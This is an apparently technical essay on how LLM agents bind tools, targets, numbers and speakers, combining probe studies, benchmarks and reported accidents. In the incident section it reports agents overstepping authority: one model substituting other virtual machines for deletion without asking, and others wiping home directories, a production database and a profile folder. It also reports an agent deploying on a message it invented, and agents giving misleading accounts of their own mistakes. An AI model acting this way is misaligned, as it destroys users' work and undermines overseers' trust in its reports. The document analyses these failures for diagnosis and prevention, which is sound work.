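Researchers need to examine a model's errors to show that it held the right tool when it chose the wrong one. Wu and colleagues did this with MetaTool, a benchmark whose lists contain ten similar tools. Gemma 3 4B chose wrongly 274 times. The readout gave the same wrong tool as the model in 156 of those cases, compared with 73 for the sentence encoder. The readout therefore missed the right tool in more than half of Gemma's errors. It matched the model's wrong choice in 104 of 227 errors for Llama 3.1 8B and in 62 of 282 for Qwen 3 4B.

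A second test kept the request the same and shuffled the list of tools. Shuffling sometimes changes the model's answer, and a predictor that uses only the request cannot predict the change. When Gemma's answer changed, the last-layer readout matched the answer for the current order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times, so the readout contains some information about the model's own choice. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen and 92 and 80 for Llama, so neither met the criterion for success set in advance.

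The tool vectors seemed more useful as a warning of wrong choices, but they added little to knowing what kind of list the model was given. The model is more likely to choose wrongly when a request's vector is almost equally close to two tool vectors. In three models, closeness to a tie separated wrong calls from right ones on BFCL with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. But there were only 10 to 19 wrong calls per model, and nearly all came from lists in which at least two tools had example requests. Knowing only whether a list was of this kind gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, and within those lists, closeness to a tie gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.63. Comparing the model's probabilities for the tools' full names worked better in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.89, though it takes more computation.

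The original abstract claimed that the *chosen* tool is readable, but the chosen tool is not the right one when the model makes a mistake. *ASA* also supports Chen's claim only indirectly, because Wu and colleagues describe the method as steering whether the model calls a tool at all.

In both papers, changing a model's internal state can change its choice of tool, but the papers differ on where in the model the choice happens. Chen's attention boost helped only in the last quarter of the layers, and Chen places the failure there. In Llama 3.1 8B, which both studied, the advantage of Wu and colleagues' steering direction over simply raising the tool name's score was greatest at layer 16 of 32. The methods and tasks differ, so both findings could be true. A model might make part of the choice from the request in earlier layers, then combine information about the tools in later ones.

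The present evidence suggests that models usually have access to the right tool's description when they choose wrongly, but it doesn't show that they usually select that tool and then fail to name it. A stronger test would take wrong calls that models wrote freely and check whether a readout finds the right tool more often than it could from the request alone. It would also keep the request fixed and vary the list, as Wu and colleagues did. All these results come from open models of at most 32 billion parameters.

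### Page elements that do not exist

Sometimes an agent names something that was never on the list. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, using a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, the prompt contains a simplified version of the page and a list of possible actions, such as clicking a particular link, each with an identifier for the page element. The prompt also includes an instruction, in capital letters, not to output any action that is not on the list.

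The model did so anyway in 32.6% of 2,071 actions. In one case, the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list. Clicking the "Shop" link would have been suitable.

In this selection error, the model seems to have planned a typical way to find a car online and written an identifier to match. It did not mix up two listed items, because confusing "Shop" with "Sell" would have produced the identifier of a real element. When the researchers translated the model's intermediate vectors into words, the later layers of such runs gave "Search", "Enter", "Find" or "Explore". In many runs the Chinese word for "search" came up first, followed by the English one. The model had settled on a kind of action but had not connected it to anything on the page, so the identifier was not bound to any content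 in the prompt.

The list still affected these errors. When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the vectors for the list, the probability that the model would write "Search" fell to 33%, while it stayed at about 67% when they scrambled the task description. They do not know which feature of the list matters. In another test, they removed the valid action the model had chosen and ran the step again. The model invented an action in 38% of cases, so lacking a suitable option can lead the model to invent one but often does not.

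A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Steering along the direction of a probe at a later token replaced 85% of the invented actions with actions on the list, though not necessarily ones that helped with the task. It also turned 7% of the valid actions into inventions. If those rates held for the whole set, the share of invented actions would fall from 33% to about 10%.

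The steering also lost much of its effect when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a standard data format. The direction therefore depends partly on the prompt's format, and a developer who changed it would have to train the probe again. Changing groups of attention heads and MLPs corrected at most 8.9% of the inventions, far fewer than steering did.

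Ordinary software can detect all of these errors by checking whether the action is on the list. It could also prevent inventions by making the model choose from the list by number. But a model that would have invented a search box on a page without one might then choose an unsuitable link, which the software would accept because it is on the list. The researchers counted any action that was not on the list, so the count of inventions may also include some output-mapping errors, such as choosing the right link but miscopying its identifier.

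### Whether to call a tool at all

An agent can also go wrong in deciding whether to call a tool, before it could confuse one tool with another. If the clerk asks for Ann's balance and the agent guesses a figure instead of calling `get_balance`, it has missed a call. If the clerk says "thank you" and the agent looks up the balance again, it has made an unnecessary call. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, sort agents' decisions by this distinction, separately from how risky each call is.

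The best-known claim that models "know" but do not act is about the decision whether to use a tool at all. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) define a tool as necessary for a question if the model gets the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. They gave four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. The models either used an unnecessary tool or failed to use a necessary one on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual ones.

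Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to read whether a tool was necessary and another to read whether the model would call one. In most of the disagreements they traced, the first probe was right but the model acted otherwise. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular at the last token in the late layers. The researchers conclude that models often correctly represent whether a tool is needed but fail to act on it.

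However, the first probe may predict failure by detecting long expressions rather than by reading a judgement, since long multiplications are harder than short sums. The probe was also much less successful on factual questions, where the wording gives fewer clues to the difficulty. The angle between the probes is not strong evidence of a failed connection either, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

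Some of the disagreements were not really mistakes either. In 1,526 of Qwen3-8B's 1,666 disagreements on arithmetic, the model called the calculator for a sum it could do without it. These calls waste time, but they don't show that the model fails to recognise when it needs help. Llama-3.2-3B's results are better evidence of a problem, because it missed a necessary call on 39% of the arithmetic questions.

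The first probe was still useful for controlling tool calls. Cheng and colleagues forced a call whenever the probe classified it as necessary and blocked it whenever the probe classified it as unnecessary. Qwen3-8B's disagreements with the researchers' definition of a necessary call then fell from 42% to 9% on arithmetic and from 30% to 20% on factual questions. These figures don't measure how many final answers were right.

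Ke, Yin and colleagues used clearer cases in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026). To test for unnecessary calls, they gave six models either no tools or only an unsuitable one, so any call was wrong. Detectors trained on the activity of MLP neurons predicted both unnecessary and missed calls before the model wrote anything, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00. A third detector, for wrong inputs, could run only after the model had written the call.

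The researchers then steered the models only when a detector predicted a mistake. The rate of unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and the share of correct calls when a tool was required rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Steering every time also reduced unnecessary calls, but made the models worse at calling tools when they needed to. Despite the paper's title, equally large random sets of neurons predicted the mistakes almost as well as the selected neurons. The information seems to be spread widely through the model, and the decision whether to call a tool has proved much easier to read from it than the choice between similar tools.

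## Right tool, wrong recipient, record or number

An agent that has correctly chosen `close_account` can still close Ben's account instead of Ann's, which is what Babu and Indukuri call an entity binding failure. If the agent calls tool $t$ on target $\hat e$, and the right tool and target are $t^*$ and $e^*$, then

$$\text{entity binding failure} = \mathbf{1}\left[\,t = t^* \ \wedge\ \hat e \neq e^*\,\right]$$

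This equals 1 for such a failure and 0 otherwise. If a request has several targets, such as a document and the person to send it to, getting one wrong counts as a failure. An agent that emails the right file to the wrong Alex has therefore failed, although it would get full marks on a test that scores only the choice of tool.

### Sixty office tasks

Babu and Indukuri gave five models 60 tasks involving emails, calendars, documents, customer records and support tickets. They ran every task with six methods, for 300 runs per method. Four of the methods required the agent to act. The other two let it ask a question or take no action if it could not settle on a target.

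No run used the wrong tool. The four methods that required the agent to act led it to act on the wrong target in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs, and giving it a retrieved list of candidates did not help. The two methods with a check never acted on the wrong target, but they completed only 31.7% and 26.0% of the tasks, compared with 74.0% for acting directly.

The errors came from a few kinds of task. The table gives the results for acting directly.

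| What makes the target hard to identify | Wrong target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Several versions of a document | 0% |
| Similar customer accounts | 0% |
| Near-duplicate titles or descriptions | 0% |
| People or things with similar names | 20% |
| The same name in several systems | 20% |
| Dates, or which instance of an event is meant | 100% |
| Neither the request nor the records settle it | 100% |

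The last row accounts for 25 of the 78 errors. These follow from the rules of the test, because the method required an action and the scoring counted any action as wrong. If a user asks the agent to delete "the old launch plan" and there are several old launch plans, the fault is reference ambiguity, since no single plan is the correct match for the phrase.

The tasks that depend on dates produced another 40 errors. All five models were wrong every time, which is worse than guessing, so they must have shared a bias toward some other event. They typically moved an internal planning meeting instead of the launch event. A model might do this because it retrieves the wrong record or because it fails to work out which event best fits the description. The request may also have been more ambiguous between the two events than the researchers intended. Babu and Indukuri accept that annotators could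 disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on.

The remaining 13 errors, in the two rows with shared or similar names, are the most likely to be retrieval errors. In these tasks the records showed which Alex was meant, and the model chose another one. These errors make up about 4% of the runs. They could still be formation errors, and Babu and Indukuri recorded only what the agents did, not what happened inside the models. If interference between similar records were the main cause, near-duplicates should have caused mistakes too, but they caused none.

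Checking also prevented many right actions. Babu and Indukuri report that the checks caused no unnecessary questions, but they counted only questions on tasks in the first row. The less cautious of the two checks stopped the agent from acting in 205 of 300 runs, and in 180 of those the records did identify a single target. It prevented all 78 wrong actions, but also at least 127 right ones.

In principle, this check lets the agent act only if the best candidate has a high enough score and clearly beats the runner-up:

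$$s(\hat e) > \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad s(\hat e) - s(e_2) > \delta$$

In the experiment, the researchers put the rule into the prompt as instructions and did not calibrate any scores. A calibrated version might stop fewer correct actions.

### A second match that the agent cannot see

Whether an agent notices an ambiguity depends partly on what its tools return. Suppose the bank's search tool finds two customers called Ann but returns only one record, with a note that there are two matches. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) compares this with a search that lists both records. Most earlier agents acted on the single record when the search returned only one, but most of them stopped doing so when it listed both. The newest models always opened the second record and then never acted.

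The second account's details had never entered the earlier agents' context, so the agents had not confused the two accounts. Preventing the mistake would have taken a different search tool rather than a better memory for which details belonged to which account.

By the same paper's rule, the agent should look a record up if a read-only call can settle the matter, and ask the user if none can. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) similarly uses a prompt that tells the model not to ask about anything its tools can retrieve. At the bank, the agent can look up which Ann holds a joint account. If both do, the agent has to ask the clerk which one is at the counter.

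### Losing the target between steps

Many tasks require several actions on the same record. The agent might have to find an account, add a note to it, change its renewal date and then email its owner, with the later instructions referring to the account only as "it" or "that account". *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, tested eight models on such tasks.

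Agents that began with the right target later switched to a wrong one in 18% of workflows. In workflows with at least three scored actions, agents acted on a wrong target 3% of the time in the first two actions and 28% of the time in the third.

I find this better evidence of retrieval errors than the single-step test. The agent had already identified the right record, probably not by luck, since early mistakes were so rare. If the earlier call was still in the context, so was the right pairing, and the agent used a different one. But the researchers designed the workflows to cause such switches, for example by adding a record with the same name partway through. An agent that then takes "the account" to mean the newer record has reinterpreted the request, which is not quite the same as retrieving the wrong content for it.

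### Right equations, wrong numbers

In office tasks, it's often debatable which target the user meant. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which the prompt specifies every value. One task is to decide how many batches of each product a factory should make. A batch of one catalyst earns 7.12 and takes 1.85 hours in the reactor and 5.99 hours on the packaging line. The reactor is available for 69.83 hours and the packaging line for 20.61 hours. The prompt gives similar figures for the other products.

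The model writes a program, and standard software runs it to find the best plan. To get the right answer, the model must choose the right structure, such as maximising earnings within two limits on hours, and put each number in the right place in it. Gao and colleagues call the ability to choose the structure "modelling" and the ability to place the numbers "binding".

One way to isolate binding is to keep a problem's structure fixed while adding data. Planning deliveries takes the same equations for 5 warehouses as for 25. With about 1,400 tokens of data, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-Nano both solved all 50 delivery problems. With about 23,000 tokens, GPT-5 solved 90% and GPT-5-Nano 32%. Averaged over three kinds of problem, GPT-5's success rate fell from 83% to 68% and GPT-5-Nano's from 72% to 11%.

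Some of this fall would happen even if no single number became harder to place. One wrong number usually spoils the answer, so if a model places each number correctly with probability $p$, it gets all $k$ of them right with probability

$$p^k$$

If a model gets each entry right with probability $p = 0.999$, independently of the others, it would get a table of 42 delivery costs entirely right 96% of the time, but a table of 625 only 54% of the time. The risk of at least one error grows in the same way for an agent that updates 600 accounts, but not for one that needs a single account number.

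Gao and colleagues also sorted the failures on factory problems. They counted a failure as a binding error if the program had the right number of variables and constraints but gave the wrong best value. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, nearly all failures were structural. At 32 billion parameters, 86% of failures were binding errors. This share rises partly because larger models make fewer structural mistakes. The binding errors counted may also include some structural mistakes, since a program with "at least" in place of "at most" still has the right number of constraints.

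This category covers different kinds of error. GPT-5 wrote a program with 13 constraints and got 12 exactly right. The remaining constraint, a limit on late deliveries, had an extra coefficient of 3.16 that belonged to a limit on safety risk. This is much like a swap in visual memory, where a real value ends up in the wrong place. On a delivery problem, Qwen2.5-7B copied a table of 42 costs correctly but gave every warehouse a capacity of 100. It seems to have filled in a default value, and did not confuse one warehouse with another.

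To test retrieval without any optimisation, the researchers hid random identifiers in long texts and asked for the one paired with a particular key. The texts also contained lookalike keys that differed from it by a single character. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 96% to 63% as the texts grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The number of lookalikes also grew, from 3 to 32, so the test does not separate the effect of interference from that of length.

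When the models had to return several identifiers at once, accuracy fell from over 90% to 0% between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues attribute this to errors multiplying, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the number of identifiers only doubled, from four to eight. A model that gets four right 90% of the time should get eight right about 81% of the time. The test also limited answers to 128 tokens. Eight identifiers contain 288 characters, and random strings break into very short tokens, so a complete answer probably did not fit. The gradual decline with one identifier is the more reliable result.

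### Letting software carry the numbers

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to put the data in a file, so the model writes code that reads the numbers instead of copying them. They tested this method on 150 problems of three kinds and added a control in which irrelevant text made the prompt as long as the original.

| Model | Numbers in the prompt | Numbers in a file | File and a padded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
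| GPT-5-Nano | 38% | 65% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49% | 69% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 100% | 99% |

The padding made no significant difference, so the gain did not come from a shorter prompt. But the researchers prepared the file from the correct data and labeled every field, so they had already done much of the binding. The results therefore do not show that the models had held the right pairings before.

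The method can also lower accuracy. On problems about power lines, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 40%, mainly because the model applied a unit conversion twice when it could no longer see the numbers. Across all 11 kinds of problem with tabular data, the file alone barely changed GPT-5's average, from 86.2% to 85.8%. For the paper's headline figure of 95.8%, the model also received up to three rounds of feedback based on the correct answer.

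Without a prepared file, the model has to make its own. GPT-5-Nano's accuracy was 78% with a correct file, but it fell from 47% to 31% when the model first extracted the data itself and then wrote the program. While extracting, it renamed fields, left some out, and recorded "90% confidence" as 90 instead of 0.9. Training helped. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to extract the data was paired with an untrained model that wrote the program, they solved 58% of the factory problems. A model trained to do the whole task solved 51%. On problems larger than those in training, the scores were 11% and 9%.

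The bank is in a better position than the factory because its customer data is already in a database with labelled fields that software can copy from.

### Wrong values in customer service and office work

Studies of more realistic tasks find many wrong inputs but rarely separate swapped identifiers from other mistakes. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated 490 customer-service phone calls with seven models. Six of the models scored within 6.4 percentage points of one another on choosing the right operation, but their overall scores spanned 24.4 points. Wrong input values contributed to that spread, as did doing things in the wrong order, breaking rules and telling callers the wrong thing.

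Some wrong identifiers in phone calls are not binding errors. Mishra and colleagues describe a call in which the agent passes on a wrong tracking number because speech recognition garbled one digit before the model received it. Errors can also arise after the model has written its reply. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, dropped digits and substituted letters were among the most common faults in the agents' speech, though the text behind the speech may have been correct.

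*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes office agents that called the right tool but assigned a personnel case to the wrong person. In another case, an agent searched for an incident using the wrong format for its identifier, found nothing, and created a new incident. The most common mistake of this kind was choosing the wrong value from a fixed list, such as the wrong type of link between two records. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 715 runs in which agents either failed to find the evidence they needed or attached it to the wrong person, step or question. The count combines the two, so it doesn't measure how often agents mixed up evidence they had already found.

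### Which safeguard prevents which error

At the bank, the available safeguards would catch different faults:

| Fault | Asking the clerk | Software copies the number from the chosen record | Checking that the number appears in the context | Working out the target again from the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two customers are called Ann | Prevents it | No help | No help | Helps if it leads to a question |
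| The agent chooses Ben's record for Ann | Helps only if the agent is in doubt | No help | No help, since Ben's number is there too | Catches it if the second attempt is right |
| The agent chooses Ann's record but writes 4147, which is nobody's account | No help | Prevents it | Catches it | Catches it |

Agents are poor at judging when to ask for clarification. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which agents tended to invent missing inputs instead of asking for them, and asked too few questions as conversations grew longer. Changing the prompt mostly replaces one mistake with another. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test of data-science agents, prompts that encouraged questions led agents to ask many needless ones, while stricter prompts led them to choose an interpretation silently.

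Better identifiers help with copying and retrieval. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents* (2025) reports that Claude retrieves items more precisely when tools return readable names or simple numbers instead of long random codes, though it gives no figures. It also advises developers to name an input `user_id` rather than `user`, which makes clear that the tool takes an identifier. Names alone would bring back the problem of the two Anns, so the bank would do better to list them as "1: Ann Lee" and "2: Ann Moore". An agent is less likely to miscopy 1 or 2 than 4417 or 4471, but it can still choose the wrong Ann.

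Checks before execution can cover more of the faults, depending on what they compare. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built one that examines the tool, then its inputs, then whether the request allows more than one reading. For the inputs, each value $v$ that should come from the context must follow from some piece of evidence $e$ in it:

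$$\forall (p,v)\ \ \exists e:\ \mathrm{DerivedFrom}(p,v,e)$$

Here $p$ is the input that receives the value. If a user asks for a payment of $30, this rule blocks a call for $300. It would not block the use of Ben's account number, 4471, in a request about Ann, because 4471 follows from the statement that it is Ben's account. A second rule has to catch that error by using a language model to check whether the whole call suits the current step of the task. In the tests, however, GPT-5 wrote the description of that step after seeing the proposed call, so the description could have repeated a wrong target from the call.

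The results fit this concern. On tasks chosen for their incomplete requests, the check missed 2.1% of the runs with wrong actions, while a model simply asked to judge the runs missed 44.3%. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks where most wrong actions involved the wrong tool or input, the check missed 18.7% and the simple judge missed 32.4%. The check also interrupted 13.0% of the successful WorkBench runs, less than half the simple judge's rate. In the last part of the check, She and colleagues hide the proposed action from the model that looks for other readings, so that it does not just justify the agent's choice.

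Hiding the earlier choice matters even more when a task takes several steps. Locking the first account number and reusing it can keep an agent from drifting from Ann's account to another. In Suresh Babu and Indukuri's tests, this eliminated drift, but when the researchers planted a wrong target at the start, the lock raised wrong actions from 907 to 2,746 because it also stopped the agents from correcting themselves. Having a small, cheap model reread the original request before each action reduced wrong actions to 189. However, the agents then asked 2,056 unnecessary questions instead of 743, and the share of workflows they completed correctly fell from 29% to 25%.

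## Reported accidents in which agents acted on the wrong thing

After a real accident, the only evidence may be the user's description, a few screenshots and whatever the agent wrote afterwards, whereas researchers running a test know which target was right and can repeat the run. The accidents below involve coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a user's computer. Most of the accounts come from users, who rarely post about runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how common such accidents are. OpenAI's statements are stronger evidence because the company investigated several cases.

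### Deleted home directories

A home directory is the folder that holds a user's own files. On Mac and Linux computers, a variable called HOME stores its location, so `$HOME` in a command might stand for `/home/ann`. The computer stores this pairing of a name with a content, but an agent has to keep track of it to predict what a command will do.

In July 2026, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex began reporting lost files after the release of the GPT-5.6 model. One user, Matt Shumer, said the model had deleted almost everything on a Mac, according to reports linked by the AI Incident Database. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, looked into "a handful of reports" and described the cause in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). He said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox (a restricted area for the agent)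 and no automatic review of its commands. The model tried to make HOME point to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

Sottiaux calls this "an honest mistake", which leaves open what kind of mistake it was. The model may have been wrong about what HOME stood for at that moment. This is easy to get wrong, as a harmless command shows:

```
HOME=/tmp/job1 echo "$HOME"
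```

It prints the location of the user's real home directory, not `/tmp/job1`, because the shell (the program that runs the commands) fills in `$HOME` before the new value takes effect. A delete command in place of `echo` would erase the user's files. A model that expected `/tmp/job1` would have represented the wrong pairing. That would be a formation error, though caused by misunderstanding the shell rather than by interference between two similar items. Or the model may have stored the temporary location under another name and then written `HOME` instead, which would be a retrieval or output-mapping error.

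Of all the accidents here, this one best fits a binding error, but a mistake about HOME doesn't explain every report. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* mentions users who lost entire production databases, which such a mistake would not normally delete. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a second-hand summary, reports that OpenAI later told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME. That instruction makes sense under either explanation, because a mix-up over some other variable is less likely to lead to the user's own files.

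HOME was also involved in an accident in August, but in that case the agent may have targeted it intentionally. According to *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026), the developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of agents filling the disk with temporary files left in `/tmp`, and asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of that folder, which the system would clear later. Fable wrote a script to detect which agents were still running, and Guillemot called it over-complicated. Fable then started a critical review of its own design without being asked. The review triggered a safety classifier twice, and each time the system switched to a less capable model, ending with Opus 4.8.

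Opus 4.8 noticed that deleting a link inside `/tmp` might destroy the files it pointed to elsewhere. It wrote a script that was supposed to delete only things inside `/tmp`. To prove that the script would not delete anything else, it ran it on the home directory, and the script deleted the directory. Much of the work was also on GitHub, and Guillemot used Codex to reconstruct other files from fragments on the disk.

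Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "fatal variable collision", which normally means that a program used one variable name for two things and one value replaced the other. But according to Guillemot, the agent named exactly the target it intended. Its mistake was to test an unproven safeguard on real files when an empty dummy folder would have been enough, and better binding would not have prevented that.

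Both accounts could be true. The agent may have targeted the home directory on purpose, and a variable collision may have made the safeguard fail. For example, HOME might have held a path inside `/tmp` when the script ran its check and the real path when it ran the deletion. In that case the model may have lost track of a variable's value when it wrote the script, as in the Codex cases, but the mistake would have been in the safeguard, not in the choice of what to delete.

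### One folder with two names

In another August accident, a user asked an agent for a backup. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, a Tom's Hardware article based on the user's Reddit post, reports that the agent decided it had put the backup in the wrong directory. It then deleted the user's profile folder, which it took to be the misplaced copy. The user wrote that the agent replied only, "Sorry, typo."

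The computer ran Windows, but the agent was apparently using a Unix-style shell, which writes the Windows path `C:\Users\` as `/c/Users/`. Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent expected the Windows form and mistook `/c/Users/` for a temporary backup. If so, it treated one folder with two names as two folders. The bank could have a similar accident if its payments system listed Ann's account as 4417 and its archive listed it as A-17. An agent that mistook A-17 for a stray duplicate might close it, and Ann would lose her only account.

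Whether this was a binding error depends on what the agent had read. If earlier output had shown that the two paths led to the same place, the agent failed to represent a pairing that its context contained, which is a formation error. Otherwise, it acted on an unchecked assumption. Converting the path to its Windows form would have helped, but listing the folder's contents might not have, because a good backup contains the same files as the original.

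A typo would be an output-mapping error. The agent might have meant to delete a backup folder inside the profile but left off the last part of the path, which would produce the command in the report. In the Tom's Hardware explanation, however, the agent wrote the path it intended. At most one of these explanations is right, and the published details aren't enough to tell which.

### A production database in a disposable role

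In July, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live production database. The agent was helping to rework some comparison pages and had permission to read the code, run commands and fix problems in the database. It later confessed, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The fullest account, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), takes its title from that confession and is a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post.

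The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases, to compare two versions of that structure. To do this, Prisma may need a scratch copy, called a shadow database, which it empties and rebuilds from the project's recorded changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting users, reviews and nearly 130 records about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the recorded changes were out of date and didn't include them. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources.

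Antipov writes at one point that the agent took the production database for a temporary one, and at another that Prisma did. These are different claims. Prisma did what the command specified, so the question is why the agent wrote that address there:

- It may have confused the production database with a test database. That would be a clear binding error, but Antipov mentions no second database that it could have confused with the first.
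- It may have put the right address in the wrong part of the command, since the command can also take the address of a database to compare. This would resemble GPT-5's misplaced coefficient on the factory problems, where a real value ended up in the wrong constraint.
- It may have meant to use that address as the shadow database without taking into account that Prisma would empty it. The agent would then have had the right pairing of address and database, and its mistake would have been about what the tool does.

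The third explanation needs the fewest assumptions if the agent had only one address. The report doesn't rule out the second.

Acting on the wrong target can also look like a binding error even when the model knew the target was wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from internal use. A user authorised the deletion of virtual machines (simulated computers) 1, 2 and 3. When the model couldn't find those names where it looked, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It terminated active processes and removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

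The model apparently kept the two sets of machines apart, so this is a misdirected action but not a binding error. The summary comes from a monitor that OpenAI uses to look for misaligned behaviour, and it describes a deliberate substitution after a failed search. Someone who saw only the request and the commands would likely think the model had mixed up some numbers. OpenAI judges such behaviour from the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and generally attributes it to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

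### Who wrote "Please deploy"?

An agent also has to represent who sent each message. In January 2026, the developer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview a draft article and list its five worst typos or errors. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) reports that the agent found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft with the errors still in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

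Something similar happened during a search for cheap flights. The agent asked whether to rerun the search for some missing routes, then answered itself that this was enough and that "I" would check the remaining routes manually. Other users have reported similar cases, including one in which the agent wrote an instruction to shut down an H100, a powerful AI chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user.

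A conversation reaches the model as a single stream of tokens, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. The software around the model, often called the harness, adds those markers, runs the agent's commands and returns the results. In April 2026, Dwyer argued in *Claude mixes up who said what* that the fault seemed to be in the harness. On this view, the harness labels some of the model's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why the model is so sure that the user wrote them. If so, the model is correctly reading a false record and makes no binding error.

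Dwyer later added an update saying that several readers doubted this because they had seen similar behaviour in other interfaces and models, including on ChatGPT's website. This counts against a bug in one company's harness, although the reports are anecdotes and different programs can have similar bugs. The problem also seemed to appear when conversations approached the model's maximum length. That pattern fits either explanation, since models may lose track of speakers in long texts, and a harness could mislabel messages when it shortens or summarises a long conversation. The model's confidence doesn't help much in deciding between them, because a model that had misattributed the message would probably be just as sure.

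A wrong label also doesn't explain why the message was written. An agent reasoning about flights has no obvious reason to write that it will check a website manually, but a user might well reply that way. So the model probably wrote a reply that Dwyer was likely to give. Language models can do this because they learn from text by all kinds of speakers. Further training and turn markers keep them to the assistant's part.

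The harness may have labelled the invented reply as Dwyer's, in which case the attribution error was in the software. Or the model may have written the marker for a user's turn itself, and the harness may have accepted it. Both would be at fault in that case, since a harness can check whether the user typed anything. Or the harness may have correctly labelled the reply as the model's, and the model treated it as Dwyer's anyway. Only this last possibility is a binding error in the strict sense, and it is realistic. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking partly from the style of the text, not just from its label.

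One of the cases in Dwyer's update may not involve attribution. The agent asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and went ahead as though the user had agreed. It may have mistaken its own question for the user's approval, but it would have done the same thing if it just hadn't waited for an answer.

### Why an apology is weak evidence

The agents gave inconsistent explanations for these accidents. One blamed a typo, one accepted all the blame, and one blamed the user. Even a sensible explanation can go beyond the evidence. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's account of an earlier accident, in which Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Claude read the log and found a delete command that listed three project folders and then `~/`, the home directory. It concluded that the agent had "accidentally included" `~/`.

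The log shows that the command included `~/`, but not that the agent put it there by accident. The agent might, for example, have been trying to remove a project folder named `~`. It would then have selected the right folder, but the shell would have expanded the name to the home directory.

When a model explains an action in a new session, it has only the text of the log. In the same session, its attention can still reach the vectors it computed earlier, but its explanation may not draw on them. Some systems also switch models partway through, as happened to Guillemot, so the model that explains an action may not be the one that took it.

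An apology would also be likely whatever the cause. If $a$ is the apology and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two possible causes, then

$$\frac{P(c_1\mid a)}{P(c_2\mid a)}=\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}\times\frac{P(a\mid c_1)}{P(a\mid c_2)}$$

Suppose an agent would apologise after 90% of mix-ups between two databases and 85% of mistakes about what a tool does. Its apology would then multiply the odds of a mix-up, rather than a tool mistake, by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Text the agent wrote before the accident is better evidence. If it had called the production database "the test copy" before running the command, that would strongly suggest a mix-up.

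### Logs and repeat runs that could settle the cause

For each accident, a particular record would rule out some of the explanations, and repeat runs with one change could test the others.

| Accident | What to find in the log | What to change in repeat runs |
|---|---|---|
| Codex and HOME | The exact command and the value of HOME when it ran | Give the temporary directory its own variable |
| Guillemot's home directory | The value of HOME when the script checked it and when it deleted | Use separate variables for the check and the deletion |
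| The backup | What the agent wrote about the folder before deleting it | State that both paths lead to the same folder |
| The production database | Whether the agent had the address of any other database | Provide a disposable database with its own address |
| "Please deploy" | The model's raw output, including turn markers, and the labels in its next prompt | Keep the words of the message and change only its label |

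In the last case, the raw output and the next prompt could settle most of the dispute without repeat runs. The harness was at fault if the model wrote the sentence in its own turn and the next prompt labelled it as Dwyer's, whereas the model was at fault if the label was correct.

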